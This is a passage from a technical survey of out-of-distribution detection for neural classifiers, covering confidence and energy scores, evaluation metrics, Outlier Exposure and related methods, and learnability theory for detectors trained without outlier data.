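# Out-of-Distribution Detection Without OOD Data: Its Assumptions, the Use of Simulated Outliers, and Its Limits for Safety

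## What out-of-distribution detection does, and where OOD data enters it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns classifiers, neural networks that sort images, texts or sounds into a fixed list of classes. A detector flags inputs on which the classifier's answer is probably worthless, so that the system can reject them or pass them to a person.

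A classifier trained on cats and dogs can only return "cat" or "dog" when given a photograph of an airplane, and it may do so with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains that the airplane may contain some of the features that separate cats from dogs, and that training on cats and dogs gave the network no reason to learn what separates either from airplanes. Meaningless inputs can produce the same result. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and the network gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Nothing in the output distinguishes these failures from good answers.

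Part of the cause is the last step of the network. A classifier computes one number per class, the logit $f_i(x)$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The softmax probabilities sum to 1 over the listed classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to "none of these". The exponential also magnifies small differences between logits, so a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's gets about 20 times the probability.

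*Generalized ODIN* (Hsu, Shen and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point using conditional probability. A softmax output is the probability of a class *given* that the input comes from the training distribution. Suppose a strange input has a 0.1 probability of coming from the training distribution, and a 0.09 probability of both coming from it and being a cat. The classifier outputs the quotient, 0.9, but not the 0.1 that a detector needs.

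*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that when almost any input to a network built from ReLU units (units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero) is multiplied by an ever larger factor, the top probability tends to 1. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function plus a constant. The scaled input eventually enters a region that stretches to infinity and stays there. From then on the logits change at constant but different rates, provided that no two classes share the same linear part in a region, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, for which the evidence is experimental.

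### Which differences count

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution as the model's training set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from any other distribution. Read literally, this definition of OOD covers almost all the data a deployed system receives, including photographs from a new camera, so anyone building a detector has to specify which differences matter.

Hsu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of shift. Under *semantic shift*, the input shows something different, typically a class absent from training. Under *non-semantic shift*, which many papers call covariate shift, a familiar class appears in an unfamiliar form, such as a sketch of a dog when the training set had photographs. Image benchmarks usually count only semantic shift as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering about 40 methods, treats a blurry dog as ID because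 the classifier should still recognise it as a dog, and *COOkeD* (2025) adopts the same rule. This is reasonable if the classifier handles blur well. Otherwise, the operator may want the blurry dog flagged, but a detector that flags it will score lower on these benchmarks.

Researchers also grade OOD data by difficulty. *Near-OOD* data closely resemble the training data, and *far-OOD* data clearly differ from it. For CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, Zhang and colleagues count other object photographs as near-OOD, and digits, textures and scenery as far-OOD. ImageNet-1K's thousand classes were too varied for them to draw the line by content, so they sorted the OOD datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Detectors therefore do worse on near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K partly because of how the groups were defined.

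### Two scores from the same logits

A detector gives each input a score, with higher meaning more like the training data, and flags the input if its score falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's own top probability, the *maximum softmax probability* (MSP):

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i \, p(i \mid x)$$

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the *energy score*, which works on the logits before softmax normalises them:

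$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_i e^{f_i(x)/T}, \qquad S_{\text{energy}}(x) = -E(x)$$

Here $T$ is a temperature, which can stay at 1. The score has a minus sign because training tends to give ID inputs low energy.

If the three logits are 5, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The MSP is 148.4/158.5 = 0.94, and the energy score is log 158.5 = 5.07. Adding 3 to every logit gives 8, 5 and 4. The MSP is still 0.94, because the common factor e³ cancels, but the energy score rises to 8.07. The MSP depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on their overall level.

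Liu and colleagues illustrate the gain with two images given to a CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary CIFAR-10 picture and a house number from the SVHN dataset. The MSPs were 1.0 and 0.99, nearly useless for telling the images apart, but the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

It is less clear that the level of the logits must carry this information. The standard training loss is the negative log of the correct class's softmax probability, which also stays the same when every logit shifts by an equal amount. The loss therefore does not directly fix the logits' overall level, which is what the energy score adds. Liu and colleagues argue that training still lowers the energy of ID inputs because it raises the logit of the correct class, which dominates the sum used to compute the energy. This argument does not establish what happens to the energy of OOD inputs.

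### What ID data can settle

Choosing a threshold requires no OOD data. Suppose ten ID inputs, kept out of training, receive these energy scores:

6.2, 7.4, 7.9, 8.3, 8.8, 9.1, 9.6, 10.2, 10.9, 11.5

If the detector flags everything below 7.4, it flags one of the ten, a false-alarm rate of 10% on this sample. With so few scores, the rate on new ID inputs could be higher. Conformal prediction, a technique for calibrating thresholds on held-out data, puts a bound on it. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests batches of tabular data for harmful shift, states the standard result that, with $K$ calibration scores and a target rate $\alpha$, the false-alarm probability is at most $\lceil \alpha(K+1) \rceil/(K+1)$. For a 10% target, the bound is 2/11, or 18%, with ten scores and 10.1% with a thousand. It assumes that new ID inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs, but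 nothing about OOD inputs.

For the same reason, the ten ID scores can't be used to estimate the *miss rate*, the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts. Suppose the detector is deployed twice with the same threshold. In the first deployment, five OOD inputs score 3.1, 4.0, 4.4, 5.2 and 6.6, and the detector catches them all. In the second, five OOD inputs score 5.8, 7.6, 8.1, 8.5 and 9.4, and it misses four. The ID scores are equally compatible with both outcomes, so an operator can't tell which deployment they have without OOD data or an assumption about where OOD scores fall.

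*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also states that ID data are enough to select a tolerable false-alarm rate, but that trading false alarms off against misses requires OOD data. Conversely, the miss rate at a fixed threshold does not depend on the ID scores. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (2024) describes a simulation in which the ID scores drift towards the OOD scores, which do not change. At any fixed threshold, this drift changes the share of ID inputs accepted but not the share of OOD inputs accepted.

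### The two usual measures

Papers mostly report two metrics, and computing either one requires OOD data. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input, so 50% means chance performance and 100% means perfect separation. The ten ID scores above form 50 pairs with each set of five OOD scores. The ID score is higher in 49 pairs for the easy set (an AUROC of 98%) and in 35 pairs for the hard set (70%).

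A misleading probability can still be a useful score, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores rank. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier assigned noise 91% confidence, but the MSP still separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90% because real digits mostly scored even higher.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. It measures performance at one operating point, while the AUROC averages over all of them, so the two can change by different amounts or in opposite directions. In Liu and colleagues' tests of a CIFAR-10 network on six OOD datasets, replacing the MSP with the energy score cut the average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%, but raised the average AUROC only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, the FPR95 improved but the AUROC got worse.

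How good the energy score looks depends on the OOD data as well. Zhang and colleagues, using an ImageNet-1K network, measured these AUROCs:

| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |

The advantage is limited to far-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues note that most datasets in the earlier literature are far-OOD, which probably made newer scores look better. Absolute performance is also modest. Across 14 models with ImageNet-1K as the ID data, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 above 60% for scores of this family, including the MSP and the energy score.

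Comparing FPR95 figures between papers takes some care because the definition varies. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, as does *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error. Their FPR95 is therefore the share of *ID* inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. That threshold changes with each OOD dataset. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) objects to tailoring thresholds to individual test sets, since a deployed detector needs a single threshold for every input it receives.

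### Three places where OOD data can enter

OOD data can play a part in training the model, in tuning the detector and in testing it.

The network learns from outliers directly during training. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their CIFAR-10 network with a penalty on ID images whose energy was too high and on outlier images whose energy was too low. The outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection scraped from the web, excluding anything that also appears in CIFAR. The average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. Real data collected for this purpose are called *auxiliary outliers*, and the size of that drop explains much of their appeal.

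Many detectors have parameters that the builder can tune after training, such as a temperature or a cut-off for large activations. A *tuning set* that includes OOD examples lets the builder pick the values that best separate in-distribution inputs from OOD ones. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) tuned ODIN, a refinement of the MSP, this way. The MSP has nothing to tune, and neither does the energy score if $T$ stays at 1.

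Testing uses OOD data to measure the miss rate, and the result means little if the test outliers resemble those used in an earlier stage. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues therefore use 597 ImageNet classes for training and 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for tuning, none of which overlap with the test categories. In the previous version of their benchmark, training and test categories overlapped, which they say silently turned detection into ordinary supervised classification.

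The phrase "without OOD data" can rule out OOD data in training, tuning, testing, or some combination of these. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, the group of methods labelled "without outlier data" excludes outliers only from training. The benchmark still uses OOD validation images to select model checkpoints and to set the parameters of detectors added after training. Hsu and colleagues exclude OOD data from both training and tuning, but still test on OOD datasets. In deployment, OOD data may be missing for all three uses. The robotics paper *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) calibrates its threshold on ID data alone because true OOD labels are unavailable, and acknowledges that the resulting guarantee applies only to ID data. The operator of such a system can check how often it raises false alarms, but has no measurement of how often it misses OOD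 inputs.

### Two things called simulation

Researchers respond to missing OOD data by simulating something, and the word covers two different activities.

One approach is to make stand-ins for the unknown inputs. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) remove some classes from the training set, train a network on the rest, and tune the detector to flag the removed classes. *Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors for Open-Set RF Fingerprinting* (2026), on recognising radio transmitters by their signals, describes the same procedure and calls the removed classes "simulated or proxy OOD data". Stand-ins can also be artificial. Hein and colleagues trained on noise images, and RBC Borealis' *Out-of-distribution II*, an overview of the field, describes generative models that produce pictures close to the training data but outside every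 known class. In this report, *simulated OOD data* means both kinds of stand-in.

In the other activity, researchers imitate ignorance in an experiment by withholding real OOD data from training and tuning, so that the test resembles a deployment in which nobody foresaw these inputs. The data usually come from ordinary datasets. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) recounts that Hendrycks and Gimpel made evaluation easier by re-purposing existing datasets as OOD examples. SVHN, for example, contains real photographs of house numbers, which the experiment treats as unknown.

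Many experiments tune on stand-ins for OOD data and withhold the OOD data used for testing. Mondal and colleagues, for example, tune on removed classes and then measure performance on separate OOD datasets not used in tuning. The two steps can go wrong independently. Poor stand-ins may produce a poor detector, which a test on properly withheld data can reveal. If the withholding is imperfect, as when outlier categories recur between training and test, a poor detector can get a good result.

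## Why a detector should not be fitted to particular outliers

One way to build a detector is to collect outliers and train a network to separate them from the training data, either as an extra "none of these" class or with a separate yes-or-no classifier. Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2019), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that this can work in practice, because the extra class would have to cover so much. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so there are about $10^{7398}$ possible images. Most are noise, and the builder has to decide whether the extra class includes noise or only natural photographs. Either way, a finite sample must capture the diversity of the whole class, and the network must become much more complex to represent it. Shafaei and colleagues call this an assumption, so it is open to experiment.

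If no sample can cover the space of possible outliers, any set of them reflects what the builder thought of or could download. A network trained to separate that set from the in-distribution data can lower its loss by using any difference between the two, including resolution or colour balance, without learning what is distinctive about the in-distribution data. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe this failure in models trained on outliers from the web. The models rely on low-level differences between the two datasets rather than on what the images show, and do badly when test images come from a new source.

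Better training would not remove the problem. Suppose a network trains on equal numbers of ID inputs and collected outliers. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that the best possible discriminator outputs

$$p(\text{ID} \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{ID})}{p(x \mid \text{ID}) + p(x \mid \text{collected})}$$

where the terms on the right measure how common $x$ is in each set. Take a kind of input that makes up one in 10,000 of the ID data and one in a million of the collected outliers. It is very unusual, but the formula gives it a 99% probability of being ID. The score measures whether an input is more typical of the training data than of the collected outliers, so an input that is rare in both can get any score at all.

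Training a detector without outliers does not entirely avoid the choice of which outliers to fit it to. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove that a detector which scores each input by its probability density under the ID data, with no outliers in training, ranks inputs exactly as the ideal discriminator between ID data and uniform noise would. They consider noise a poor substitute for the images a classifier is likely to receive.

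### OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues designed OD-test to measure how much detectors overfit to the outliers used to build them. Earlier evaluations often used two datasets, so that the outliers in the test came from the same dataset as the outliers used for fitting. OD-test uses three:

1. A model trains on the *source* dataset, which defines what is ID. This leaves a family of possible detectors, for example every possible threshold on the MSP.
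2. *Validation* outliers from a second dataset, together with held-out source images, determine which member of the family to use.
3. The chosen detector then has to separate new source images from *target* outliers, which come from a third dataset that played no part in the first two steps.

The test sets contain equal numbers of source images and outliers, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The experiments used seven image datasets, from MNIST digits to the 96 × 96 photographs of STL10, along with two kinds of noise. They tested each method on all 308 compatible triplets and, for comparison, on 46 pairs under the two-dataset design.

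The yes-or-no classifier was nearly perfect on the pairs, but its average accuracy fell to 68% on a third dataset, with either network architecture. If it still accepted almost all source images, as its results on the pairs suggest, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers. The methods with the most freedom to adapt to the validation outliers generally lost the most accuracy. ODIN, the refinement of the MSP, adjusts only a temperature, a threshold and the size of a small change to the input. It did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

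Every method in the experiment used validation outliers, if only to set a threshold, so OD-test compares heavy use of outliers with light use and does not show that detectors should avoid them altogether. The validation outliers came from one dataset at a time, so the 68% is the result for a network fitted to a narrow selection. Shafaei and colleagues advise practitioners to collect the widest variety of outliers they can and to use them with a method that is unlikely to overfit.

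These accuracies are dated and can't be compared directly with the AUROCs in later work. ODIN no longer leads. In the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, its near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 is 82.9%, against 88.0% for the plain MSP, and on ImageNet-1K it beats the MSP only on far-OOD data. No other method is consistently best either. ASH, which removes most of the activations in a late layer of the network, has the best far-OOD result among the ImageNet-1K detectors that leave the trained network unchanged (95.7%), but its far-OOD result on CIFAR-10 is 78.5%, well below the MSP's 90.7%. Mondal and colleagues found in 2026 that the ranking of detectors also changes with the tuning set, so the warning about overfitting has held up better than the original ranking.

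### The case for real outliers

The main opposing view is that the trouble lies in narrow sets of outliers, and that a broad one teaches a network something general. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, fine-tuned classifiers to answer normally on ID data and to spread their probability evenly over the classes on auxiliary outliers. The method, Outlier Exposure, minimises

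$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\left[-\log p(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{aux}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \log p(i \mid x')\right]$$

The first term is the usual classification loss, where $y$ is the correct class. The second is a penalty on each outlier $x'$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight (0.5 for images and 1 for text). If an outlier produces the logits 5, 2 and 1, the top class gets a probability of 0.94 and the penalty is 2.40. The penalty would fall to its minimum, $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, if each class got a probability of one third.

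Hendrycks and colleagues kept the outliers for training separate from those for testing, and didn't tune the method to any test set. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the unseen OOD datasets in each row:

| ID data | Auxiliary outliers | MSP before | MSP after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 80 Million Tiny Images | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 73.1% | 87.9% |
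| Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet-22K | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 (scenes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.5% | 90.6% |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | WikiText-2 | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC (questions) | WikiText-2 | 82.1% | 99.3% |
| SST (film reviews) | WikiText-2 | 61.6% | 89.3% |

The network that recognized house numbers was trained with ordinary photographs as outliers, and it became better at flagging emojis and letters of the alphabet, which look nothing like those photographs. This result seems to contradict the selection argument.

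Part of the explanation is that Outlier Exposure does not produce a plain discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues derive the score that an ideally trained network would give:

$$S(x) = p(\text{ID} \mid x)\,\max_y p(y \mid x, \text{ID}) + \frac{1}{K}\bigl(1 - p(\text{ID} \mid x)\bigr)$$

The combined score multiplies the discriminator's probability by the ordinary classifier's confidence, so it is high only when both are high. The discriminator gave the unusual input from before a 99% probability of being ID. If a ten-class classifier is only 40% confident in its best guess for that input, the combined score is about 0.40. An ordinary ID input with the same discriminator probability and 95% classifier confidence scores about 0.94. The classifier learned its confidence from ID data alone, and it can catch some of the outliers that the collection missed.

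Bitterwolf and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs from the OpenImages collection as outliers. The table gives each detector's FPR95 (lower is better):

| Detector | OpenImages (same source) | SVHN | CelebA (faces) | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain classifier, MSP | 63.7% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 60.4% |
| Separate discriminator | 0.0% | 6.2% | 8.7% | 83.8% |
| Outlier Exposure | 3.5% | 9.6% | 0.5% | 54.1% |

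The discriminator makes no errors on new images from its own outlier source, and it generalises well to house numbers and faces. The breadth of the outlier data clearly matters, since OpenImages is far more varied than any single outlier set in OD-test. On CIFAR-100, whose small object photographs closely resemble the ID data, the discriminator accepts far more outliers than a classifier trained without outliers. Outlier Exposure avoids that failure, but improves on the plain classifier by only six points.

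The energy score that Liu and colleagues fine-tuned on outliers is more exposed to this problem. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that its training objective has the same ideal ranking as the discriminator, without the classifier's confidence as a second check. In their experiment, it detected house numbers and faces very well but accepted 65.6% of the CIFAR-100 images, more than the plain classifier's MSP did.

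### Breadth and closeness

Hendrycks and colleagues also varied the outlier set. They exposed a CIFAR-10 classifier to different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which rises when more of the flagged inputs are real outliers. Ten classes gave 78.5%, thirty gave 85.1% and fifty gave 85.3%, and adding more after that barely helped. A CIFAR-100 classifier exposed to the ten CIFAR-10 classes hardly improved. The number of images mattered less, since 50,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images worked nearly as well as the full collection.

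Even varied outliers are not enough if they are too easy to recognise. Making outliers by adding noise to the training images failed because the network memorised the noise pattern and detected nothing else. In the text experiments, editing the outlier sentences to look more like the ID text improved detection significantly because it removed superficial cues. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports further evidence that outliers should be close to the ID data, from CIFAR-100 classifiers trained with house numbers, CIFAR-10 images or specially made near-OOD images as outliers. However, when Hendrycks and colleagues gave the hardest outliers more weight, detection of noise got slightly worse, although detection of the hardest test inputs improved.

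They also conclude that the auxiliary outliers need not resemble the outliers met later. This holds for their digit classifier, because almost any photograph is far from its training data, but it holds less well when the later outliers are close to the training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data and OpenImages as the auxiliary outliers, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that Outlier Exposure cut the average FPR95 from 67.6% to 35.0% but raised the FPR95 on CIFAR-10 images from 80.6% to 84.6%.

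Zhang and colleagues got a much better near-OOD result for CIFAR-100, where Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC from the MSP's 80.3% to 88.3%. Their near-OOD group contains CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and the auxiliary outliers are ImageNet pictures. The categories don't overlap, but Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, so half of the test group comes from the same source as the outliers. This shared source probably explains much of the gain. With a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID data, the near-OOD gain shrank to 1.5 points, and far-OOD detection got 1.1 points worse.

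Until recently the method's weakest results were on large problems. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight existing methods that use auxiliary outliers with nine that do not. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, plain Outlier Exposure had an FPR95 of 13.8%, against 19.6% for the best method without outliers. On ImageNet-1K it did worse than the best method without outliers, with an FPR95 of 61.9% against 48.6%.

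Their own method, RecOE, does better on both. It works on the feature vector that the network computes just before the logits, and learns two sets of directions in the space of these vectors. One set, $U_{\text{in}}$, has to reconstruct the ID vectors accurately and the outlier vectors badly, and the other, $U_{\text{aux}}$, has to do the opposite. With $z$ as the feature vector, after normalising it and subtracting the mean of the relevant set, the score is the difference between the two reconstruction errors:

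$$S(x) = \lVert z - U_{\text{aux}}U_{\text{aux}}^{\top}z \rVert^2 - \lVert z - U_{\text{in}}U_{\text{in}}^{\top}z \rVert^2$$

RecOE reached an FPR95 of 4.4% on CIFAR-10 and 36.3% on ImageNet-1K. Its advantage on ImageNet-1K comes from near-OOD data, where it accepted 41.2% of the outliers, compared with 71.2% for Mahalanobis++, a strong method that uses no auxiliary outliers. On far-OOD data Mahalanobis++ did better, accepting 27.9% compared with RecOE's 31.5%. The near-OOD result is the best recent evidence for using auxiliary outliers, and near-OOD inputs are the ones on which methods without them do worst.

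Some of the gap may come from more training on ID data, an effect the comparison doesn't separate from that of the outliers. The methods without outliers used a network with 68.7% classification accuracy, while fine-tuning for RecOE raised the accuracy to 75.7%. When Shen and colleagues froze the network and trained only the two sets of directions, the FPR95 was 46.8%, less than two points better than the best method without outliers, so the large gain depends on retraining the network.

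A version of RecOE that modelled only the auxiliary outliers had an FPR95 of 76.6% on ImageNet-1K, compared with 38.2% for a version that modelled only the ID data. This suggests that a detector that models only the collected outliers detects new ones poorly.

Other successors are designed to make better use of the available outliers. MixOE blends each ID image with an outlier, pixel by pixel, to produce intermediate examples, and *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) develops the idea for classes that differ in small details. MixOE has not reliably improved on plain Outlier Exposure. It did worse on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues (a near-OOD AUROC of 88.7% against 94.8%), and Shen and colleagues also found it worse on ImageNet-1K. For text, *AP-OOD* (2026) uses C4, a very large collection of web pages, as its broad outlier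 set, and can use as many auxiliary examples as are available. The paper acknowledges that training data fully indicative of later OOD inputs are hard to find.

The argument against fitting a detector to particular outliers is much weaker when the builder knows what the outliers will be. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on images of plant diseases, treats a classifier with an explicit OOD class as a rough upper bound on what is achievable when the OOD distribution is known and labelled. For example, if a factory camera regularly photographs an empty conveyor belt, there is no benefit to leaving those pictures out of training. However, the explicit class still offers no protection against kinds of outliers that the builder did not include in it.

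### What auxiliary outliers cost

Someone has to find a broad collection of outliers and remove everything that belongs to the training classes. Peng and colleagues note that outliers downloaded from the web often include ID classes, and that cleaning them by hand is expensive. Training on an uncleaned set makes the classifier unsure about some of the things it should recognise. To address this, they sort the collection by energy score. Images that score above one threshold join the training classes, images below a lower threshold serve as outliers, and the method discards the rest. Both thresholds are quantiles of the labelled ID data's scores. The energy score already has trouble with near-OOD data, so an outlier that closely resembles a training class may end up with that class's label.

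Training outliers can also overlap with test outliers. Zhang and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure on ImageNet-1K, partly because they had difficulty finding training outliers that did not overlap with their test data. ImageNet-21K is the natural place to look for outliers, but one of their near-OOD test sets takes its 980 categories from it, so anyone who trains on ImageNet-21K has to remove those categories first.

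Large collections can also cause legal and ethical problems. 80 Million Tiny Images, for years the standard outlier set for CIFAR, was withdrawn by its creators after other researchers pointed out that it contained offensive images. In medicine or home monitoring, realistic outliers may be other people's scans or recordings, which a builder can't simply download and may not be allowed to keep.

Studies disagree about the effect on the classifier. Zhang and colleagues measured losses of only about half a percentage point in ID accuracy, and Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost none. Li and colleagues report significant damage to accuracy, both on ID data and on familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. They attribute the second problem to the training objective, which pushes the classifier to be uncertain on a large set of inputs. This matters if the system should still recognise a blurry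 dog as a dog. Li and colleagues also found that Outlier Exposure improved detection on most of their benchmarks but not on MNIST digits, which differ greatly from natural photographs. *BootOOD* (2025) and *GAFD-CC* (2025) cite drawbacks of this kind, along with poor coverage and bias towards familiar types of outlier, as reasons to develop methods that need no outlier collection.

### What "scalable" can mean

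Researchers who prefer detectors built without OOD data often call them scalable, a word with several meanings that the evidence supports to different degrees.

Scaling can mean that a detector keeps working on outliers nobody foresaw. The selection argument and OD-test give good reason to think that a flexible network fitted to a narrow outlier set won't scale in this sense. They don't show that a detector built from ID data alone will do better than one exposed to a broad set, and in experiments with Outlier Exposure, the exposed detectors have done better on average. The exceptions are mostly outliers close to the training data that the auxiliary set doesn't represent, and large classification problems, where plain Outlier Exposure has trailed the best methods that use no outliers.

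Not fitting a detector to particular outliers can also mean that a builder can move the method to a new model or task without collecting more data. This is the strongest argument for doing without outliers. The MSP and the energy score can be applied immediately to any trained classifier, whereas Outlier Exposure needed separate collections for small images, larger images and text, each with its own filtering. Retraining takes additional time, but not a prohibitive amount. At the speed Shen and colleagues report, four passes over ImageNet-1K with RecOE take nearly five hours. For a hospital or a factory with unusual sensors, finding a suitable collection is likely to be harder than retraining.

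The remaining meaning is that performance holds up as the number of classes and the size of the inputs grow, and the argument does not support that claim. More possible inputs make outliers harder to sample, but they also make the training data harder to describe. In OD-test, every method was much less accurate on large images than on small ones, with averages between 60% and 78% even for the better detectors. Most methods were also much less accurate on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10, which has the same image size and number of training images but 10 classes instead of 100. Zhang and colleagues later found that the near-OOD AUROC of the MSP, which is constructed without any outliers, also falls, from 88.0% on CIFAR-10 to 80.3% on CIFAR-100.

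## What must be assumed when no OOD data is seen

A detector built only from ID data has to flag outliers without having seen any. Researchers can use learning theory to work out which assumptions about outliers such a detector needs, and which are sufficient.

Let $D_{\text{in}}$ be the ID distribution and $D_{\text{out}}$ the distribution of the outliers that the system will meet. The learner can draw as many samples from $D_{\text{in}}$ as it likes, but none from $D_{\text{out}}$. In deployment, inputs come from the mixture

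$$D_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,D_{\text{in}} + \alpha\,D_{\text{out}}$$

where $\alpha$ is now the share of inputs that are OOD. The detector $h$ accepts or flags each input, and its risk is the share of inputs on which it is wrong:

$$R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

Here $R_{\text{in}}$ is the false-alarm rate and $R_{\text{out}}$ is the miss rate. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, a detector that accepts everything has a risk of 0.1, so a useful detector must have a lower risk.

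The ID samples contain no information about $D_{\text{out}}$, so any information about it must come from a set of possibilities fixed in advance. In the theory, a pair $(D_{\text{in}}, D_{\text{out}})$ is a *domain*, and the set of pairs that might occur is the *domain space*. An assumption about outliers restricts this set. OOD detection is *learnable* if a single algorithm, given enough samples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk on every pair in the set.

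### Why no score works against every outlier

OOD detection is impossible without some restriction on the OOD distribution, even for a learner that knows $D_{\text{in}}$ exactly. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that if different inputs can share a score, some OOD distribution has the same distribution of scores as the ID data, so the AUROC against it is 50%.

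For example, let the ID data follow the standard normal distribution N(0,1), and let the score be the density, so that 1.3 and −1.3 get the same score. Now suppose the outliers are ordinary ID values with the minus signs removed. Anyone who saw a batch of them would soon notice that none are negative, but their individual scores have exactly the same distribution as ID scores. A score that is higher for smaller numbers would reach an AUROC of 75% on these outliers, but only 25% if the outliers were all negative instead.

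Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath conclude that comparing detectors is useful only once someone has specified the family of OOD distributions that matter.

### When ID and OOD data overlap

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, an extended version of a 2022 conference paper, looked for conditions that any learnable problem has to meet. If $\alpha$ is unknown, one of these is that for every value of $\alpha$

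$$\inf_h R_\alpha(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R_{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R_{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\inf_h$ means the lowest value that any available detector can approach. (Their $R_{\text{in}}$ also counts ID inputs that receive the wrong class.) The condition requires that avoiding false alarms and avoiding misses don't conflict. It is necessary because the training data look the same whatever $\alpha$ turns out to be. If the best detector for rare outliers differs from the best one for common outliers, the learner has no way to know which to choose.

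Overlap creates this conflict. Suppose ID values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and OOD values evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. Accepting everything brings the false-alarm rate to zero, and flagging everything brings the miss rate to zero, so the right-hand side of the condition is zero. But values between 0.5 and 1 could come from either source. If 10% of inputs are OOD, the best detector accepts those values and has a risk of 0.05. If 90% are OOD, the best detector flags them and has the same risk, so no single detector is best in both cases.

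The set of all possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions includes pairs that overlap, so Fang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is not learnable on that set for any class containing more than one distinct detector. They prove a similar result for the AUROC. The learner sees the same ID data no matter which outliers it will later face, so a single ranking has to be nearly optimal against all of them.

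In-distribution and OOD data could plausibly overlap in practice. A small, blurred photograph might show a dog or a wolf. A bank's chatbot might receive "Can I cancel it?" from a customer with a lost card or from someone who meant to write to a gym. Fang and colleagues think some near-OOD tasks involve overlap, and they call a theory of near-OOD detection an open question.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, doubt that it makes sense to require the right answer where ID and OOD data overlap, since a fixed classifier gives identical inputs the same output whatever their source. The wolf would still get the wrong label, but no detector given only the photograph could prevent that. Garov and Chaudhuri therefore focus on problems where a perfect detector exists.

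### Why separation is not enough

The *support* of a distribution is, roughly, the region where its samples can fall. If the ID and OOD supports are disjoint, no input could have come from both, so a perfect detector exists, although the learner still has to find it from ID samples.

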